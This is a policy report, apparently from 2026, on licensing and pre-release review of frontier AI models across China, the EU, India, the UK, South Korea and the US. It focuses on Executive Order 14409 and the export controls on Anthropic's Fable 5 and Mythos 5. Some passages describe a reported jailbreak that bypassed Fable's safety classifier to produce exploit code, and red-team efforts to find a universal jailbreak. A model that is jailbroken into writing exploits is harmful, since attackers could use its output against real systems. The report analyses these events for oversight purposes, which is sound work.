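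It is unclear how tightly Beijing will restrict AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The same month, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, and also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees the two statements together as a sign that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. The October proposal fits that reading because it creates the means of control but exempts most of the ways Chinese companies sell their models.

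### The European Union: duties on models and a power to recall them

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products that companies build with them. The duties on model developers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in California's law.

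A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The deadline depends on training rather than release, so officials may know of a model months before its launch. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the heavier duties apply, but the developer may still release the model.

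These duties are to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A company that signs the code writes a safety report on each model and gives it to the Commission's AI Office by launch, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The office does not have to reply before the model goes on sale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

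A developer that publishes a model's weights still has these duties. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. According to the Act's recitals, the rules do not cover a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to what the company sells and do not affect people's rights.

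The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, with access that can include the source code. It can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can contest the decision in the EU's courts. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

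This power lets the Commission halt a model's availability but doesn't require developers to get approval before release, though the difference could be smaller in practice. The Commission learns of large models early, and its power to "restrict" availability might let it act against a model that has been announced but not launched. Like any halt power, it is of little use once a model's weights are published.

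### The European Union: checks on high-risk systems

The AI Act does require companies to complete a check before selling AI systems, but only for particular uses. These "high-risk" systems include those used to screen job applicants, score credit or mark exams, and those that are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A hiring tool built on a frontier model would be a high-risk system, but the model itself is not.

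For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses the system itself, then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on European goods and enters the system in an EU database. It does not need an official's approval. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need a certificate from a notified body, which is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has authorised to check products. In those cases the provider has to wait for a decision, as it would for a permit, but the decision comes from a certifier rather than a ministry.

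None of these duties has started. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, one of its main reasons was that the technical standards were not ready. Europe had written the duty before companies had an agreed way to show that they met it, and then had to postpone it. Critics of licensing had raised the same difficulty in Washington in 2023. China avoided the problem by setting numerical pass marks, which is easier for tests of what a chatbot says than for tests of how dangerous a model might become.

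### India asks for permission and drops the demand

India's attempt was much shorter-lived. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to online platforms. Anyone offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India needed the government's explicit permission and had to label the output as possibly wrong. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply. The advisory followed a public row over an answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

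The advisory did not specify how to apply, who would decide, by what standard or how soon. It also did not define which models counted as under test, although nearly every developer describes its newest model as experimental in some respect. Start-up founders and investors protested. Within three days a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the demand was aimed at large platforms and would not apply to start-ups. Lawyers doubted that India's information technology rules gave the ministry the power to make this demand.

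On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a new one that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the permission requirement. In November 2025 the government's AI governance guidelines concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now. The episode provides little evidence about how well approval works, because India never ran a scheme that could be judged. It does show that a government can quickly drop a demand for permission that lacks both a clear legal basis and a procedure.

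### Voluntary tests in Britain and a framework law in South Korea

The United Kingdom set up a state body to test frontier models in November 2023, now called the AI Security Institute. Leading developers agreed at a summit that month to let governments test models before release, but no law requires them to, and the institute cannot block a launch. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet given the institute pre-release access. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. The government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

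South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending. Developers of the largest models must also identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The computing threshold for these models is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as in California.

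The ministry can investigate violations and order a company to stop or correct them, but a developer does not need the ministry's consent to release a model. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would hardly affect a company able to train such a model, so the main incentives to comply are the ministry's orders and the risk to the company's reputation.

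The table applies the six questions from the start of the report to each set of rules. India's row describes the advisory of 1 March 2024, which was in force for two weeks.

| | Legal duty? | If the authority is silent | Models and events covered | Standard | Length of review | Challenge to a refusal or order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, public services | Yes, to file before launch | The company waits | Public services that can sway opinion; not internal use or weights alone | National standard, published | No limit in the measures; two months on average in Beijing | No route in the measures |
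| EU, general-purpose models | Yes, to notify, evaluate and reduce risks | Release goes ahead | Heaviest duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, on the EU market | Act and code of practice, both published | No review required before release | Yes, in the EU's courts |
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 and August 2028 | Sale goes ahead after self-assessment; otherwise the provider waits for a certifier | Listed uses and regulated products | Published Act, with technical standards | No single limit | Yes, against a certifier's decision |
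| India, March 2024 | Doubtful | The platform waits | "Under-testing" or unreliable models offered in India | None | No limit | No route in the advisory |
| United Kingdom | No | Release goes ahead | Models that developers choose to share | Set by the institute | Agreed with the developer | No power to refuse |
| South Korea | Yes, to manage risks and inform users | Release goes ahead | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; high-impact uses | Act and decree, both published | No review required before release | Under general administrative law |

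## April to June 2026: Claude Mythos and the executive order

On 20 March 2026 the White House advised Congress not to create an AI regulator. Anthropic then announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Less than seven weeks after the White House gave its advice, one of President Trump's economic advisers compared the review of new AI models to the approval of medicines. The administration responded to Anthropic's model with Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review.

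### Anthropic and OpenAI set their own limits

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

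These skills help defenders repair software but also help attackers break into it. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work, and Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits.

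No law or official order required Anthropic to hold Mythos back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy either, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks. The limits did not cover internal deployment. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems.

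OpenAI, by contrast, released a model of similar ability, GPT-5.5, to the public in late April, with filters that block many requests about hacking. Security workers who pass its vetting can get a version that refuses fewer requests. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not significantly more capable. In May OpenAI built its security programme, Daybreak, around these three levels of access.

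Anthropic therefore restricted who could use its model, while OpenAI mainly restricted what most people could do with its model. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* quotes OpenAI as doubting that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos. The two companies could make opposite decisions on public release because no public rule applied to either of them.

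In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. Its reasons were security and a possible shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported.

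On 2 June, about five weeks after the objection, Anthropic extended Glasswing to around 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company worked closely with the US government and others for several weeks beforehand. Kahn had called the government's handling of Mythos "a kind of ad hoc licensing", and noted that officials had not given OpenAI's programme the same scrutiny. Anthropic itself originally decided to hold Mythos back, but the delay in expanding access looks like an early case of de facto licensing.

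### Why officials changed their minds

The administration had little reason to take Anthropic's word about the danger. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to bar the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Vice President JD Vance had also told a 2025 summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

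Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive and helped to reopen communication with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Boak and O'Brien reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) that in mid-April she arranged to meet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss the model. Mitchell reported in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) that officials also feared AI-enabled cyberattacks before the November midterm elections.

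GPT-5.5 made it harder to treat Mythos as an isolated case. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described OpenAI's model as matching Mythos and Chinese developers as racing to catch up. Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, who may have wanted to justify a policy change. But the timing supports it, and Anthropic's partners did use Mythos to find serious flaws, more than 10,000 by early June according to the company.

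Officials disagreed on what to do. In *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, LaCasse summarises a Politico report of three camps. David Sacks, who had stepped down in March as the White House's AI adviser but remained influential, wanted to put innovation first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, fearing that foreign adversaries could turn them into weapons. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models.

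Agencies also competed to run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the role for CAISI, its testing body, while the intelligence agencies had more access to classified information and more hacking expertise. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

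### The May draft and the cancelled signing

The New York Times reported on 4 May that the administration was considering mandatory government oversight of models before release, according to Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). The options included a formal review, but some officials preferred to give the government early access without the power to block a release. Others wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

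On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process in which developers would release models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). That would have been an approval requirement. Wiles responded publicly that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". When officials briefed companies on a draft order on 19 May, it provided instead for a voluntary review of up to 90 days.

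Sources disagree about whether the draft order made review mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a "90-day mandatory" review, formal powers for the government to evaluate models, and reporting duties for developers. The leaked text, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, contains none of these. It calls the framework voluntary and includes the same clause against licensing as the final order. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) correctly describes both versions as voluntary but treats the licensing clause as a later addition. Officials had worked on several drafts, so an earlier one may have been stricter, but the one prepared for Trump's signature was voluntary.

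Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Sacks had called him to object, and Kahn reports similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the voluntary review.

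Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would become de facto licensing and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accepted that these risks were real but thought them worth taking. They argued that without the order, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that officials set case by case. The dispute over expanding Glasswing supports their argument, since officials had intervened without any published procedure.

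Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubted that CAISI had the capacity for 90-day reviews. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who had counted six model releases in a recent three-month period. If CAISI had reviewed every release at that rate, it would have had about six models to examine at any one time with 90-day reviews, or about two with 30-day reviews.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted stricter rules. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives had written to him that week asking for compulsory testing and approval. A poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute found that 87 percent favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and people may support such a power in principle without considering its drawbacks. Still, the result suggests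 that Sacks did not speak for most of Trump's voters.

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, finds two notable changes from the draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. The commerce secretary also gained a formal role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

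### What Section 3 provides

Much of Executive Order 14409 deals with the government's own defences, including securing federal networks, hiring cyber specialists and coordinating repairs to vulnerable software. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review.

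Section 3(a) calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, makes the determination after consulting other officials. Literally, this means setting the threshold, but BGR and other analysts take it to include deciding which models cross it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its model's assessment.

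In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks described an agreement that the order would apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to incremental updates. The order itself contains no such limit. The NSA could adopt Sacks's reading or set a threshold low enough to cover routine updates, and outsiders might never find out which it had done.

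Section 3(b) describes three things the voluntary framework must let developers do. Under 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. Developers of the most capable models have a strong reason to ask, because the threshold is secret and they cannot check a model against it themselves. The order sets no deadline for the answer.

Under 3(b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The framework must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property. The order does not specify whether "access" means using the model through an API or receiving a copy of its weights. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects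 the limits on access to weights to affect whether developers take part. The order gives officials no power to block the release because of what they find.

The 30 days run up to release to trusted partners, and the order sets no date for public release. Many news reports instead described the period as running up to public release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), for example, describes companies submitting models up to 30 days "before releasing them to the public". Suppose that Alder, the company in the earlier example, plans to give its model Heron to selected hospital software firms on 1 March. Officials could have access from 30 January. The order would then allow Alder to release Heron to the public in April, in September or never.

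Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. His claim is plausible for release to partners, if a company has a finished model ready a month ahead. It is less convincing for public release, because the partner stage can last much longer than the review. When Trump signed the order, Glasswing's first partners had already had access to Mythos for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic was still developing the safeguards it wanted before a general release.

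Section 3(b)(iii) lets developers work with the government to select the trusted partners. Anthropic had set up Glasswing in April as its own programme, but this clause gives officials a share in the choice. Its stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure. The order provides no criteria for choosing partners, no way to settle a disagreement and no right of appeal for a company left off the list. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that the same arrangement in the draft would let officials favour some companies over others. Wiles had said the administration would not show such favouritism.

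Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The clause only limits what officials can do under Section 3, though Sacks said the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime. Ten days later, the government used export law to restrict two Anthropic models.

### Light cooperation or control by discretion

Many early readers saw the order as a mild form of cooperation, and a developer can ignore its framework without breaking the order. Latham & Watkins called it "light-touch" and stressed that it imposes no mandatory obligations on developers. The White House science office denied that the government would oversee all new models, saying such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Anthropic called the order an important step, and Altman said it "gets the balance right".

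Other readers expected the voluntary system to lead to something stronger. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) thought it could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and BGR noted that the industry still feared a later mandate. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map* welcomed that prospect. It argued that cybersecurity is unusually well suited to a legal threshold because testers can check fairly objectively whether a model exploits a given flaw. The order would thus create the test that a mandatory system needs, but no way to bind a reckless developer.

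This argument is convincing about measurement but leaves out safeguards. A test can show that a model can break into a computer without showing whether the developer's filters will stop a determined user from making it do so. Anthropic and OpenAI had reached different conclusions about public release partly because they relied on safeguards to different degrees. An agency with power to approve models would need to judge the safeguards as well as the capability.

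The essay *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, also from Just Security, argues that the order gives officials discretionary control, continuing the way the Trump administration already governs. Even without a licensing law, it argues, the government can gain power over a market by controlling who gets access to an important technology. Under Section 3, officials can use a secret test to designate a model, then agree with its developer to limit access to chosen partners indefinitely. The leading developers may accept this because it gives them official backing and makes it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. Section 3 also has the agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group.

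The order allows this outcome but does not require it. The claim that large developers benefit also only partly fits what happened in May, when Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against an almost identical draft. They may have doubted that officials would treat their companies as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, that would be a reason to worry about a system with no published criteria.

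## June 2026: export controls on two Anthropic models

Ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. This was the first time the US government had used export law to control access to an AI model. The controls ended after 18 days, before any court ruled on whether the law covers such access.

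### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

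Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release.

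Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding reached the administration, reportedly through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter notifies one company that a named export now needs a licence. Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world and including its own employees, or face criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the demand for an "individually-validated license", which means that Anthropic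 had to apply case by case. The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the danger

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, but he did not explain how. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave a fuller public account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*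 (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the bypass produced routine defensive work. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company has since tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls.

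Anthropic's test results are strong evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The government has published nothing that contradicts them, and Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Officials may still have feared that a worse bypass would follow. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

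The dispute is also about what should trigger an export control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between testing whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do and testing only whether it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong enough to nearly rule out the controls under the first test, but it is irrelevant under the second. There is a serious argument for the second test, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But a government applying that test would also have restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, and officials reportedly had no plans to do so, so the letter fits neither test well.

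That inconsistency added to suspicions that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's separate "supply chain risk" label as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That ruling does not establish why Lutnick sent his letter. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported.

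### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which Lutnick sent on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

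On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

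Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. It promised to give officials early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, so they could test both before a broad release. It also promised to share information about jailbreaks quickly and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

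Anthropic's promise of early access resembles the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, but Anthropic made it to a department that had just forced its best models offline and could do so again. The commitment on future models also goes beyond the two named in the original letter, so the department gained influence over releases it had not yet restricted.

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His wording fairly describes the negotiations, in which Anthropic changed its product until officials were satisfied, though legally the department had withdrawn a licence requirement rather than approved a model.

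### What the two cited provisions allow

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Is-informed letters are an established tool under both the act and the regulations. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. Lutnick's is-informed letter covered every foreign national.

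He cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* of the U.S. Code requires the president to run a regular process in which several agencies identify these technologies. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. The commerce secretary may then control exports of the identified technologies, including through interim measures such as an is-informed letter.

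The section thus allows a quick letter only for a technology that the agencies have already identified. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later told the House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve is-informed letters.

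Kessler's answer is reasonable for such letters in general, but it does not address section 4817, which requires the agencies to identify the technology before the secretary controls it by any means. This ground looks weak unless an earlier process had already covered models like Fable and Mythos.

The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, does not depend on that process. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in 2021 to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence services. The current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching such a service. It applies to China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

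The section is clearly meant to stop a hacker working for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department's concern a factual basis. It is harder to see how the section covers a web designer in Toronto. The government could argue that the GRU can open an account in Canada or pay a Canadian to pass on the answers, so only a worldwide rule prevents diversion. But that reasoning would extend a rule about named countries and specific exports to almost any useful online service. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

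The section also made a formal application unattractive, because BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial, which the applicant must overcome. Anthropic instead negotiated the removal of the requirement.

### Whether using a model exports any technology

Both grounds apply only if there is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines the term to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. A California chip company that shows a controlled design to a Chinese engineer on a work visa may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to China. The rule exempts permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees.

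Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, technology is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in speech or writing. Suppose a Canadian customer types a question to Heron, the model from the earlier example, in a web browser and receives an answer. The weights stay on US servers owned by the developer, Alder. Whether Alder has exported anything depends on what counts as the technology.

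Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that access to them is probably a release. But a control on the weights would mainly affect Alder's foreign employees, not ordinary customers, who never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that this could lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem that worried the government.

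Lutnick's letter went much further and treated any use of the models as a release. The Harvard essay argues that this is a considerable stretch, because a user of Fable doesn't see its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control so long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry have relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

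Congress also seems to have assumed that the law does not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill has not become law. Legislators sometimes pass a bill only to clarify what the law already says, so this one does not prove that Commerce lacked the power. But the bill and the department's opinions together make the broad reading of "release" hard to defend.

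The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, with great effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, or "object code". By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make every chatbot answer a release of the model.

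Rozenshtein suggests a different basis for control, treating some of the model's answers as the technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Heron gave the Canadian customer instructions for building such software, the answer might be controlled, and Alder would certainly have released it. Ordinary answers, such as a plan for the customer's holiday, would not be controlled.

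The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the two models but not particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help with. It adds that a ban on all access targets answers that do not exist yet, which again makes it a control on potential access. Rozenshtein partly agrees. He also doubts that remote use is an export in itself, and says that Commerce could justify a blanket ban only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

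The Harvard essay has the better argument about the letter as Lutnick wrote it. Rozenshtein's theory could support a narrower order against releasing certain kinds of dangerous information to foreigners. A developer could comply by using filters and keep the model online, so the dispute would then be about how well the filters worked. BIS would probably also have to specify which controlled items it meant.

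Another obstacle is that the regulations exclude published information and software. The Harvard essay describes this exclusion, in section 734.7, as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. The exclusion fits an open-weight model better, because Anthropic never published Fable's weights and offering a service with user accounts is not obviously publication. But it still creates a difficulty for the government. If letting someone use Fable counts as releasing the model, Anthropic had already released it to a very large public, which begins to look like publication. If use does not count as release, there was no deemed export.

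Section 4817 also bars the secretary from using it to control anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects "informational materials" from trade sanctions. The Act therefore extends this protection to controls under section 4817, although the Harvard essay treats it as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack. If a court decided that a model's answers are informational materials, it could reject section 4817 as a basis for the controls without deciding the First Amendment question.

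### The 2025 control on model weights

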